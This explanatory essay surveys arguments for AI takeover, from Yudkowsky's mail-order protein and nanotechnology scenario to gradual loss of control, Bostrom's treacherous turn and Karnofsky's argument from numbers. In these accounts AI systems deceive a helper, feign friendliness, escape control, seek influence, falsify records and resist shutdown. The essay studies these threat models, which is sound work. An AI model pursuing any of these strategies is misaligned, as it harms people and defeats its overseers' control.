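# Arguments for AI Takeover That Do Not Depend on Nanotechnology, 2019 to 2026

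## What nanotechnology did in earlier takeover arguments

An AI takeover is an event or process in which AI systems gain control of the world's future against human wishes, and people cannot regain it. A system could bring one about only if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals other than those its developers or users intended, and strong enough to get its way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk using the same two conditions.

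Misalignment does not require malice. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more advanced machines as their basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that a system trained this way might treat a microscopic picture of a smiley face as equivalent to a smiling person. While the system is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things that people like, so it appears to work. With much better tools, it can cover the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

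Human-level AI can do roughly any task that a skilled person can do remotely from a computer. A superintelligence is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Take-off is the transition from AI somewhat more advanced than today's to AI powerful enough to threaten human control. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. Much of the older literature assumed a fast take-off that ended in a single superintelligence. This left unexplained how a superintelligent program could take over when it had no hands and relied on other people's computers and power stations. Molecular nanotechnology was the usual explanation.

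In arguments about AI takeover, the word "nanotechnology" by itself nearly always means hypothetical machines that build objects, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. This usage goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler imagined tiny mobile "assemblers" that bond atoms into stable patterns and could make almost anything the laws of nature permit. Scientists also use the word for carbon nanotubes, folded DNA structures and certain microscopes, none of which can manufacture large objects to order.

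### The mail-order scenario

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter contains the best-known early version of the argument, which starts with how fast a mind could think. The fastest neurons fire about a thousand times a second, and signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concluded that it is physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times as fast as a human one. Such a brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years of thinking in eight and a half hours.

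The obvious reply is that fast thinking is little use to a mind that has to wait for human hands. Yudkowsky considered this a failure of imagination, because nothing in physics ties action to the pace of human hands. Molecular interactions take place in millionths of a billionth of a second, and Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would complete more than a million mechanical operations per second. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a human civilisation locked in a box, able to touch the outside world only through mechanical arms that crept along at microns per second. Its people would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms. He then sketched one such route for an AI:

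1. The AI learns enough about protein folding to design new proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA encodes the order of the chain.
2. It emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make such molecules and post them to customers. Some already advertised a turnaround of 72 hours.
3. It pays, blackmails or deceives one person with an internet connection into receiving the vials and mixing them as instructed.
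4. The proteins assemble into a crude "wet" machine that can take further instructions, perhaps as sound patterns from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology.

The route begins with biology because proteins fold and join up without anyone positioning them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, later called this the "soft" pathway, in contrast to "hard" methods that use a microscope's tip to move atoms one at a time.

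Yudkowsky guessed that the sequence might take about a week once the AI could solve protein folding. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, a week would amount to about 19,500 years of thought. He did not offer the sequence as a forecast, and he warned in the same chapter that every added detail makes a story less probable but more convincing. He wrote that an AI with that long to think would probably find something better. If one path was blocked, it would take another, as a hacker combines several minor flaws to gain control of a computer.

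At the end of the path, the AI needs what Yudkowsky called rapid infrastructure, a means of changing the physical world on a large scale and at high speed. Nanotechnology fit this description because its basic operations are fast and its parts are atoms, which are uniform and available everywhere, so the machines can multiply exponentially. (Forty doublings turn one machine into about a trillion.) He wrote that an AI with nanotechnology would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure, which are roughly the means that later authors substituted for nanotechnology.

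The chapter also contains the beginnings of another kind of argument. Yudkowsky considered that AIs might resemble very able humans, in which case many of them might form a rival "tribe" that beat humanity in war or came to dominate the world economy. He gave this little attention because he saw no reason for AI to reach the level of human genius and then stop. He also described an AI that takes over the internet and then holds back its competitors through economic domination, covert action, blackmail or manipulation. But he gave each of these scenarios only a few sentences, and the only route he worked out step by step relied on nanotechnology, starting with proteins mixed in a beaker.

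### Bostrom in 2014 and Yudkowsky in 2022

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already written about nanotechnology as a danger in its own right, suggesting that it might make possible weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs or biological agents (Bostrom 2009). His book *Superintelligence* (2014) then presented a more general takeover story. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter most to an AI seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation.

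Bostrom's scenario has four phases. Researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. The AI then takes over most of that work, and its intelligence grows explosively. Next it prepares in secret by forming a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and escaping from human control if it has to. Finally it acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. Bostrom suggests self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology as the weapon, because a microscopic stock would be enough to start from.

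Bostrom called the change from secret preparation to open action the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. The passage that introduces the idea, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes AI systems gradually coming to run trains, cars, factory and household robots, and military vehicles. There are accidents and a public debate about what to do, and none of this requires exotic machines.

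The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that intelligence would convert into power so readily. In a review quoted in the reading-group guide, he objected to Bostrom's claim that a modest increase in brain size had given humans their dominance, since far larger increases earlier in evolution had produced nothing similar. He argued that a superintelligence might have no more control over us than an elephant, with its much bigger brain, has over a mouse. Nanotechnology mattered to the older arguments partly because it answered this kind of doubt, by offering a concrete mechanism through which a system with only its intelligence and an email account could gain physical force.

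Yudkowsky returned to the mechanism in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence would kill everyone. As in the 2008 version, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences and gets a person to mix proteins in a beaker, without that person knowing that an AI is behind the request. In the new ending, the first tiny factory makes what Yudkowsky called "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that reproduce using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They spread around the world on high-altitude winds, enter people's bloodstreams, wait, and kill everyone at the same moment.

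Yudkowsky called the nanotechnology scenario his "lower-bound model" of what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and would probably do something better. So a critic who finds a flaw in one step has not refuted the general claim, which is that a mind of that power, given a reasonable channel to the outside world, could gain overwhelming abilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. But a lower bound supports that claim only if the scenario is possible. Yudkowsky said he chose nanotechnology because detailed analysis of its physical limits already existed. Without that example, the general claim has much less support.

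The 2022 list also used nanotechnology as a measure of how capable a system is. Yudkowsky argued that developers must get alignment right on the first attempt with an AI "smart enough to build a nanosystem", because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He also thought that somebody would need an aligned AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His stock example was using nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

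In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a different style of argument, which described a gradual loss of control. Nanotechnology stories continued to appear alongside the newer arguments.

### Four jobs for one technology

Across these versions nanotechnology does four separate jobs, and it is easy to miss how much one invention is carrying.

In earlier takeover arguments, nanotechnology gives an AI a way to act physically. The AI starts out able only to send messages and ends up controlling machinery. It still needs a human for the first step, but one deceived person is enough, and that person's part takes only an afternoon.

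In these arguments, nanotechnology is also a weapon stronger than any army. The AI in the 2008 argument could use it to rearrange the matter of the solar system without opposition, and the AI in the 2022 argument could use it to kill all of humanity at once. Neither would have to win a conventional war, in which it would need supply lines and face armed resistance.

In these arguments, nanotechnology also lets the AI act quickly and in secret. Speed and secrecy go together because each reduces the need for the other. An AI that can finish in a week does not have to hide for long, while one that needs ten years must stay hidden or seem harmless the whole time. Speed also matters against other AIs. In one of Yudkowsky's examples from the 2008 chapter, an AI solves protein folding three days before its rival and gets nanotechnology six hours before it, which may be enough time to disable the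 rival's research.

Readers most often overlook that nanotechnology made the AI systems in these arguments self-sufficient, able to keep their power, chips and machines running without human workers. An AI that killed everyone while it still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories would soon shut down. The earlier arguments avoided this problem by giving the AI machines that could copy themselves from sunlight and air.

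An argument that does not rely on nanotechnology has to fill all four roles with something else, probably several different things, which gives it more ways to fail. But these can be things that already exist, and there may be more than one candidate for each role.

### What makes an argument nanotechnology-free

An argument is nanotechnology-free if its premises still substantially support its conclusion when we add the premise that no human or machine ever builds molecular nanotechnology. The definition requires only substantial support because arguments about the future are seldom proofs.

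Probabilities make the point clearer. Let T stand for an AI takeover and N for the arrival of molecular nanotechnology in time to play a part. Then

P(T) = P(T given N) × P(N) + P(T given not-N) × P(not-N).

A nanotechnology-free argument is an argument that the chance of takeover without nanotechnology is high enough to worry about. It does not require an estimate of how likely nanotechnology is. Suppose, using invented figures, that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of arriving, and that takeover has a 50% chance if it arrives and a 10% chance if it does not. The total chance of takeover is then 10% plus 8%, or 18%. Someone who becomes certain that nanotechnology will never arrive should lower that estimate to 10%, not to zero.

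This definition separates three cases that are often confused in debate. An author may not mention nanotechnology, but the argument can still depend on something like it. For example, a story in which an AI "quickly develops the technology to do without people" may still require something that does everything nanotechnology did. An author may instead argue that takeover does not need nanotechnology, which is the claim the definition picks out. Or an author may deny that nanotechnology is possible, which is a claim about physics and engineering and does not settle whether an AI could win by other means. An author can also mention nanotechnology without making it part of a takeover argument. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists it with destructive technologies such as bioweapons and drone swarms, separately from AI takeover.

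Yudkowsky plainly did not think that takeover required nanotechnology, but the scenarios he worked out depended on it. In 2008 he wrote of nanotechnology "or other rapid infrastructure", and *AGI Ruin* lists dangerous abilities that involve no nanosystem, including hacking enough computers to build a smarter successor and treating people as machinery to manipulate. Without nanotechnology, the mail-order scenario cannot continue past the beaker step, which leaves only his confidence that a superintelligence would think of something else.

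Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, offers a clearer case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He recapped Bostrom's argument, then put superintelligence aside and argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could still defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Two of the means he mentioned are good tests of the definition.

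Engineered pathogens are not nanotechnology in the sense used here, although they are also microscopic, they multiply, and an AI might order their parts from the same DNA companies. A virus reproduces using living cells, which already exist, and it does not build objects to order. Bostrom likewise treated designer viruses and nanotechnological weapons as separate dangers in 2009. A pathogen can do only some of what nanotechnology did in the earlier arguments. It can serve as a weapon and spread before anyone notices, but it cannot mend a power line, and an AI that released one too early might kill the workers it relied on. An argument that relies only on a pathogen therefore does not fully replace nanotechnology.

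Arguments that rely on mass-produced robots more easily count as independent of nanotechnology, provided that the robots are the familiar kind, which factories assemble from metal, motors and chips. These robots offer physical reach and, in large enough numbers, force and labour. They are slower to deploy than nanotechnology because factories take time to build, and people can see the factories. A scenario in which robots double in number every few hours using whatever material is nearby still relies on the self-replication that nanotechnology supplied, but with larger machines. In Karnofsky's slower version, AIs persuade or deceive people into manufacturing robots with hidden back doors, through which the AIs can later take control.

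The table sets each job beside the replacements that Karnofsky and other later authors proposed.

| Job | In the nanotechnology stories | In later arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Physical reach | Mail-order proteins and one unwitting helper | Paid, persuaded or threatened human allies; rented property and servers; robots |
| Weapon | Self-replicating machines that kill everyone or rearrange matter | Engineered pathogens; military equipment that AIs build or already operate; hacking that disables other people's equipment |
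| Speed with secrecy | A week of work, or a hidden spread and a timed strike | Very large numbers of AI copies; good behaviour until a joint move can succeed; faked records of what AIs are doing; gradual handover of control by people themselves |
| Self-sufficiency | Machines that run on sunlight and air | Human workers at first, then robots, factories and power supplies under AI control |

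## Gradual loss of control to influence-seeking AI systems

*What failure looks like*, published by Paul Christiano in March 2019, describes how people could lose control of the world in stages, starting from the ordinary use of AI by companies, governments and armies. Christiano assumes that AI has already spread through the economy and that researchers have failed to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. He rejects what he calls the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

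In Part I of the post, society becomes extremely good at pursuing goals that it can measure, at the expense of what people actually want. In Part II, training produces systems that seek influence for themselves and eventually turn against the institutions that use them. Christiano called these "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang", and he expected each to make the other worse.

He expected a fast enough take-off to look more like the older picture, because AI would have no time to spread before the crisis. The same problems would then arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He also wrote that none of his concerns was novel.

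### Getting what we can measure

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. Trial and error does not work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

Christiano also wrote that it is easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live good lives, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Institutions already drift towards the easier goals. Machine learning would widen the gap between the easier goals and the harder ones, because it finds good strategies by trying enormous numbers of them against a score.

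One of his examples is law enforcement. He gave only the beginning and end of the story, so the steps between come from his general account. A city wants less crime but cannot observe all of it, so it judges its police by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. These measures are useful at first, because catching burglars reduces complaints and makes people feel safer. An AI system that plans police work to improve the two figures will therefore do some good.

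The system gets the same credit however it improves the figures. Once it has used up the honest methods, it improves them further by hiding police failures, suppressing complaints and giving residents a false sense of security. Eventually it coerces and manipulates residents. By then the figures are excellent and the city has no way to find out that anything is wrong.

For a while, people can repair this sort of damage by noticing the abuse, choosing better measures and banning particular tricks. As the system grows more complicated, though, the repairs become too hard for people alone, and they have to hand them to AI as well. The repair work then needs its own measure of success. If the city rewards an AI auditor for reports that satisfy the mayor, the auditor has the same defect as the system it audits. Christiano wrote that large reforms eventually meet resistance from millions of automated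 systems, each pursuing a simple goal.

Companies in this world make profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still own shares, but their advisers deceive them about what their money is achieving. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a time and each step looks much like corporate lobbying or ordinary corruption. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

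None of this requires a substitute for nanotechnology, because institutions gave the AI systems their physical reach, the systems don't need weapons or secrecy, and human workers keep the power stations running. The conclusion is correspondingly weaker. Part I ends with human values as one minor force among many shaping the future, a loss of control that does not necessarily involve anyone dying.

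### How training could select for influence-seeking

Part II is about systems that try to increase their own control over resources, institutions or force. Christiano compared them to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, all of which tend to spread unless something holds them back. The argument turns on "policies", meaning rules that connect what a system observes to what it does. It runs as follows:

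1. Training tries out huge numbers of policies and keeps those that score well.
2. With enough progress, some of these policies will understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to reach goals.
3. Some of the goals may lead a policy to seek influence.
4. Such a policy will score well in training, because good performance is how a system gains people's trust and a bigger role.
5. The training score therefore cannot distinguish it from a policy that simply does what people want.

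Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He worried that a great many goals would make influence useful, while the goal developers intend is very specific. Training changes policies gradually, however, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before a system was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But a later system that imperfectly understood the intended goal could improve its score equally well by understanding the goal better or by seeking slightly more influence. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

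A commenter raised the case of an AI trained to play a boat-racing game, which collected power-ups instead of finishing the race because its designers had given it the wrong reward. The commenter asked why, if good behaviour is the best way to gain influence, the AI did not finish the race to fool its designers. Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about selection within the system, which could favour influence-seeking patterns whatever goal the designers had specified, and less about a system that is given a goal and reasons that gaining influence is the best way to achieve it. The boat example shows that a wrong reward can produce openly bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence about systems that understand their own training.

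Once influence-seekers exist, they are hard to remove. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano called efforts to suppress influence-seeking behaviour "immune systems" and argued that they work only while the people or programs doing the suppressing know more than their targets. When AI outthinks people, the immune system must consist largely of AI produced by the same kind of training.

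In the early years, influence-seeking systems make money for their owners and give sensible policy advice. They occasionally fail. An automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist attempts to switch it off. People understand the danger in general terms, but prevention is expensive and nobody can say how large the risk is. If people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting.

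Meanwhile society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. Beyond that point influence-seekers no longer gain most from good behaviour, since a catastrophe would leave them with more control than continued service would. Christiano expected the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave in response to the shock, their misbehaviour makes the shock worse, more systems fail, and frightened people add to the confusion. After an ordinary disaster people can rebuild. After this one they would share the world with capable influence-seeking systems that they could not get rid of. (It is a further question whether separate systems, many with much to lose, would really turn at the same time.)

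He also described a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. Any response they attempt depends on the same automated institutions.

A reader who later returned to the post for examples found it "all very vague" and came to find the scenario less believable. The post does not specify whether AI systems would have to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became permanent, or how well they would have to cooperate. The complaint is fair, because Part II explains why training might produce untrustworthy systems in far more detail than how those systems would win.

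### Competing companies with nobody in charge

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. He focused on processes that continue regardless of who performs each step, and gave the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. People at the front and back can swap places without changing where the group ends up.

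In his main story, the "Production Web", technology companies start selling AI software that can manage a firm's staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts the software. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading mostly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Within a few years this network needs nothing from outside, and software and robots have replaced nearly all its workers, who leave with generous payments.

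Each company roughly maximises production in its industry, although its actual objectives are an opaque result of training. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to show a court that the companies are harming consumers. Regulators cannot follow deals made in new digital currencies. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are well defended and everyone relies on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

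Critch retold the story with the steps in a different order. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow them or lose importance. Competition to produce more leads to the same ending each time. Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

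The slow versions do not involve nanotechnology. In them, firms build, for ordinary commercial reasons, an economy that runs without people. This also explains how AI systems could become self-sufficient, which is the hardest of nanotechnology's roles to replace. The fast version is less clearly independent of nanotechnology. In it, automated organisations build factories that make more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its materials run out. At that rate, one factory would become more than a quarter of a million in a week. Critch compared this to "grey goo", the name for runaway self-replicating nanomachines.

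### Accumulating damage and a final shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis, in which advanced AI causes one abrupt catastrophe, from an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI-related harms weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

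She illustrated the idea with a 2040 scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and competing blocs have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and distrust prevents a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

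Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of the disrupted economies recovered.

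Kasirzadeh's scenario also differs from an AI takeover in that it may leave nobody, rather than AI systems, in control of the future. It is an argument for existential risk that does not depend on nanotechnology, but it is an argument for takeover only if AI systems are in control after the collapse.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument for a slow loss of control. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought to function, so they cannot neglect people entirely. The paper argues that this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both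 kinds of influence weaken.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People therefore provide most of the demand and much of the supply. Firms that insist on close human oversight will lose to firms that let AI decide. Employers and students will also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which will speed up automation. Early gains may mislead people. In a simple model in the paper, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

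**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them on, which limited how harmful they could become, because a culture that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and consume material could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations online, the text entered the training data of later models, and unrelated models can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

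Governments have had reasons to educate people and extend political rights because they needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used automated security forces would not depend on its citizens' taxes, labor or willingness to follow orders. It might also detect and stop protests before they began.

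The nearest existing case is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. *Position* (2026) uses this comparison to urge governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are wealthy and spend heavily on their citizens. But the Gulf states still support a narrower point, since their citizens live comfortably but have little political power.

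Kulveit and colleagues called that sort of outcome relative disempowerment. People stay rich or become richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, energy or land because AI systems can outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues compared disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on a system they neither understand nor influence.

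Checks and balances may not prevent this, because a remedy in one area can increase the pressure on another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of on wages, just as the state stops depending on them. Companies can meanwhile spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising for further automation. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because people form the values there that they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014, for this large claim.

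*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early signs of this process by examining disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots. It suggests that people will have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If these teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people are still nominally doing it. This link to large-scale disempowerment is still a hypothesis.

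A loss of influence counts as a takeover only if people cannot reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence together with every realistic means of restoring it. The paper adds that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment. Most people depend on electricity grids they could not repair, but they can still vote out the governments that regulate those grids.

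### Which versions need hostile AI

These accounts make different assumptions about the AI systems involved.

| Account | What drives it | What the AI systems must be like | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | Pursuit of measurable goals | Effective at hitting targets that only roughly match what people want | People lose real influence over the future |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | Selection of influence-seekers in training | Influence-seeking, and willing to act against people once it pays | Sudden breakdown, or leaders whose orders have no effect |
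| Critch's Production Web | Competition between companies | Devoted to production, with objectives nobody fully understands | Machines use up what people need to live |
| Kasirzadeh | Many separate harms, then a shock | Nothing in particular, since misuse and accidents are enough | Collapse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions' declining need for people | Good at following local instructions | Permanent loss of influence, possibly extinction |

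Only Part II needs systems that would knowingly turn against people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. But systems can be misaligned without being hostile. Part I assumes failed intent alignment from the start, and the Production Web companies have objectives that conflict with human survival. Kulveit and colleagues made the boldest claim, that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its instructions required.

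The researcher Tom Davidson doubted this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argued that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and that if AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Most people might lose their influence, but power would then be concentrated among a few humans. Davidson could not see why the small group running the leading states and AI companies would let competition ruin them too, when truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. He guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved technical alignment was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

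Kulveit answered that institutions would align their AI to themselves, and that the people nominally in charge of large institutions often serve them more than they direct them. If an American government AI serves the state, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country is a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Ownership may not help much either, because property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues had also cited the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

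Kulveit also mentioned Britain's tax authority, which descends from medieval officials who collected customs for a king who could spend the money. It now collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. On that reading, the monarchy's loss of power looks more like a forcible takeover followed by surrenders.

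The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Davidson tended to imagine AI that gives its owner honest warnings about the owner's long-term interests. Kulveit had in mind AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, which is a lower standard. A system could meet it and still tell a government only what the government likes to hear. Davidson accepted that AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power poses a coherent danger, though he thought it much smaller than the danger from power-seeking AI.

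### Would better AI repair the damage?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *What failure looks like*, said he somewhat expected people to solve the problem in Part I by default. To him, Christiano seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as weak as it is now while AI improved. Shah thought people would naturally use powerful AI to reason better, an approach Christiano himself had been promoting.

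Part I supports a partial reply. Christiano's examples include helping people find out what is true, which is hard to measure, whereas persuading them is easy to measure. A company that sells an AI adviser can see whether customers like it and keep paying, but not easily whether they have become wiser. Shah's remedy therefore works only if developers learn to train for real understanding, which is close to the problem that Part I assumes they have failed to solve. His objection is strongest where people can check advice against facts, and weaker in politics, where they may wait decades to learn who was right.

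The researcher Carl Shulman argued in the same discussion that a partial loss of control would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. If they could no longer undo the damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He allowed that a patchwork might last, with some countries under AI control and others not. Davidson later made a similar point about *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expected millions of AI systems to spend years working on alignment, at more than a hundred times human speed, during the supposed slow decline.

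But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. Working out what people would want on reflection might remain difficult even for superintelligent researchers, and might get harder as AI becomes more capable and its activities more complex. Customers might also prefer AI that flatters them, so that companies stop selling truthful AI and come to believe their own advertising. Christiano had a different reason for focusing on partly solved alignment. He thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the most realistic failures were near misses, in which they had solved enough of it to prevent the crudest disasters.

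If Shulman's argument is correct, a long decline is less likely, because societies would move quickly towards either recovery or near-total loss of control. The outcome would depend on how good their AI is when the damage becomes obvious.

### Would institutions adapt?

Davidson argued that much of the work on gradual disempowerment could wait because a slow danger gives people time to react. On this view, people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them.

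*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) made the fullest case that societies would fight back. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. He argued that threatened groups organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Institutions also differ between countries, so the European Union, China and the United States are unlikely to decline in the same way.

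Jedlička called one possible result a "social singularity", in which people abruptly change society because they expect transformative AI, perhaps before it exists. A strong enough reaction could redirect or stop AI development. But he noted that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that people who depend on AI for a living might form a powerful bloc to defend it, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

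His criticism fits some accounts better than others. Christiano expected popular movements for reform but thought they would be badly directed. In Critch's stories, regulators demand information and citizens call for a shutdown. The regulators fail because countries with looser rules attract the business, and the shutdown never happens because it would mean civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. Kulveit and colleagues discussed unrest only briefly, and their argument relied on AI security forces to contain it.

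The timing of resistance matters most. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers refuse to fire. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, automation removes these sources of leverage, so people who organise early have far more power than people who wait until the harm is plain. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a related loss. Organisations that replace junior staff with AI save money immediately, but they also stop producing the experienced people who could later check the systems or run things without them. In software, where the paper's evidence is clearest, AI output still depends heavily on human judgement and maintenance. Companies therefore have to keep paying people to do this work, which gives those people some control for now.

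## The argument from numbers and speed

Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues explained how people might gradually lose control. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky asked whether AI systems no smarter than people could win an outright conflict with humanity.

He started from the premise that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that have human-like skill at research and planning and that work together to overthrow humanity. Cooperation between separate systems is a large assumption, and he made it so that he could ask only whether they would be strong enough to win. He thought the answer mattered even without a theory of AI motives, because very few things could end civilisation if they "tried". He believed that anyone who builds such a thing ought to explain why it would not be dangerous.

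The AIs in Karnofsky's argument are human-level and have no bodies. He asked readers to imagine highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are and multiplying quickly, who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thought we should worry about them, and therefore also about a similar number of AIs.

### Three hundred million years of work

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. When training ends, the developer still has the computers and can use them to run copies. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, and that one copy working at human speed would need 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the total working time that the training budget could buy:

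10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies would outnumber Google's staff by more than a thousand to one, and the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one.

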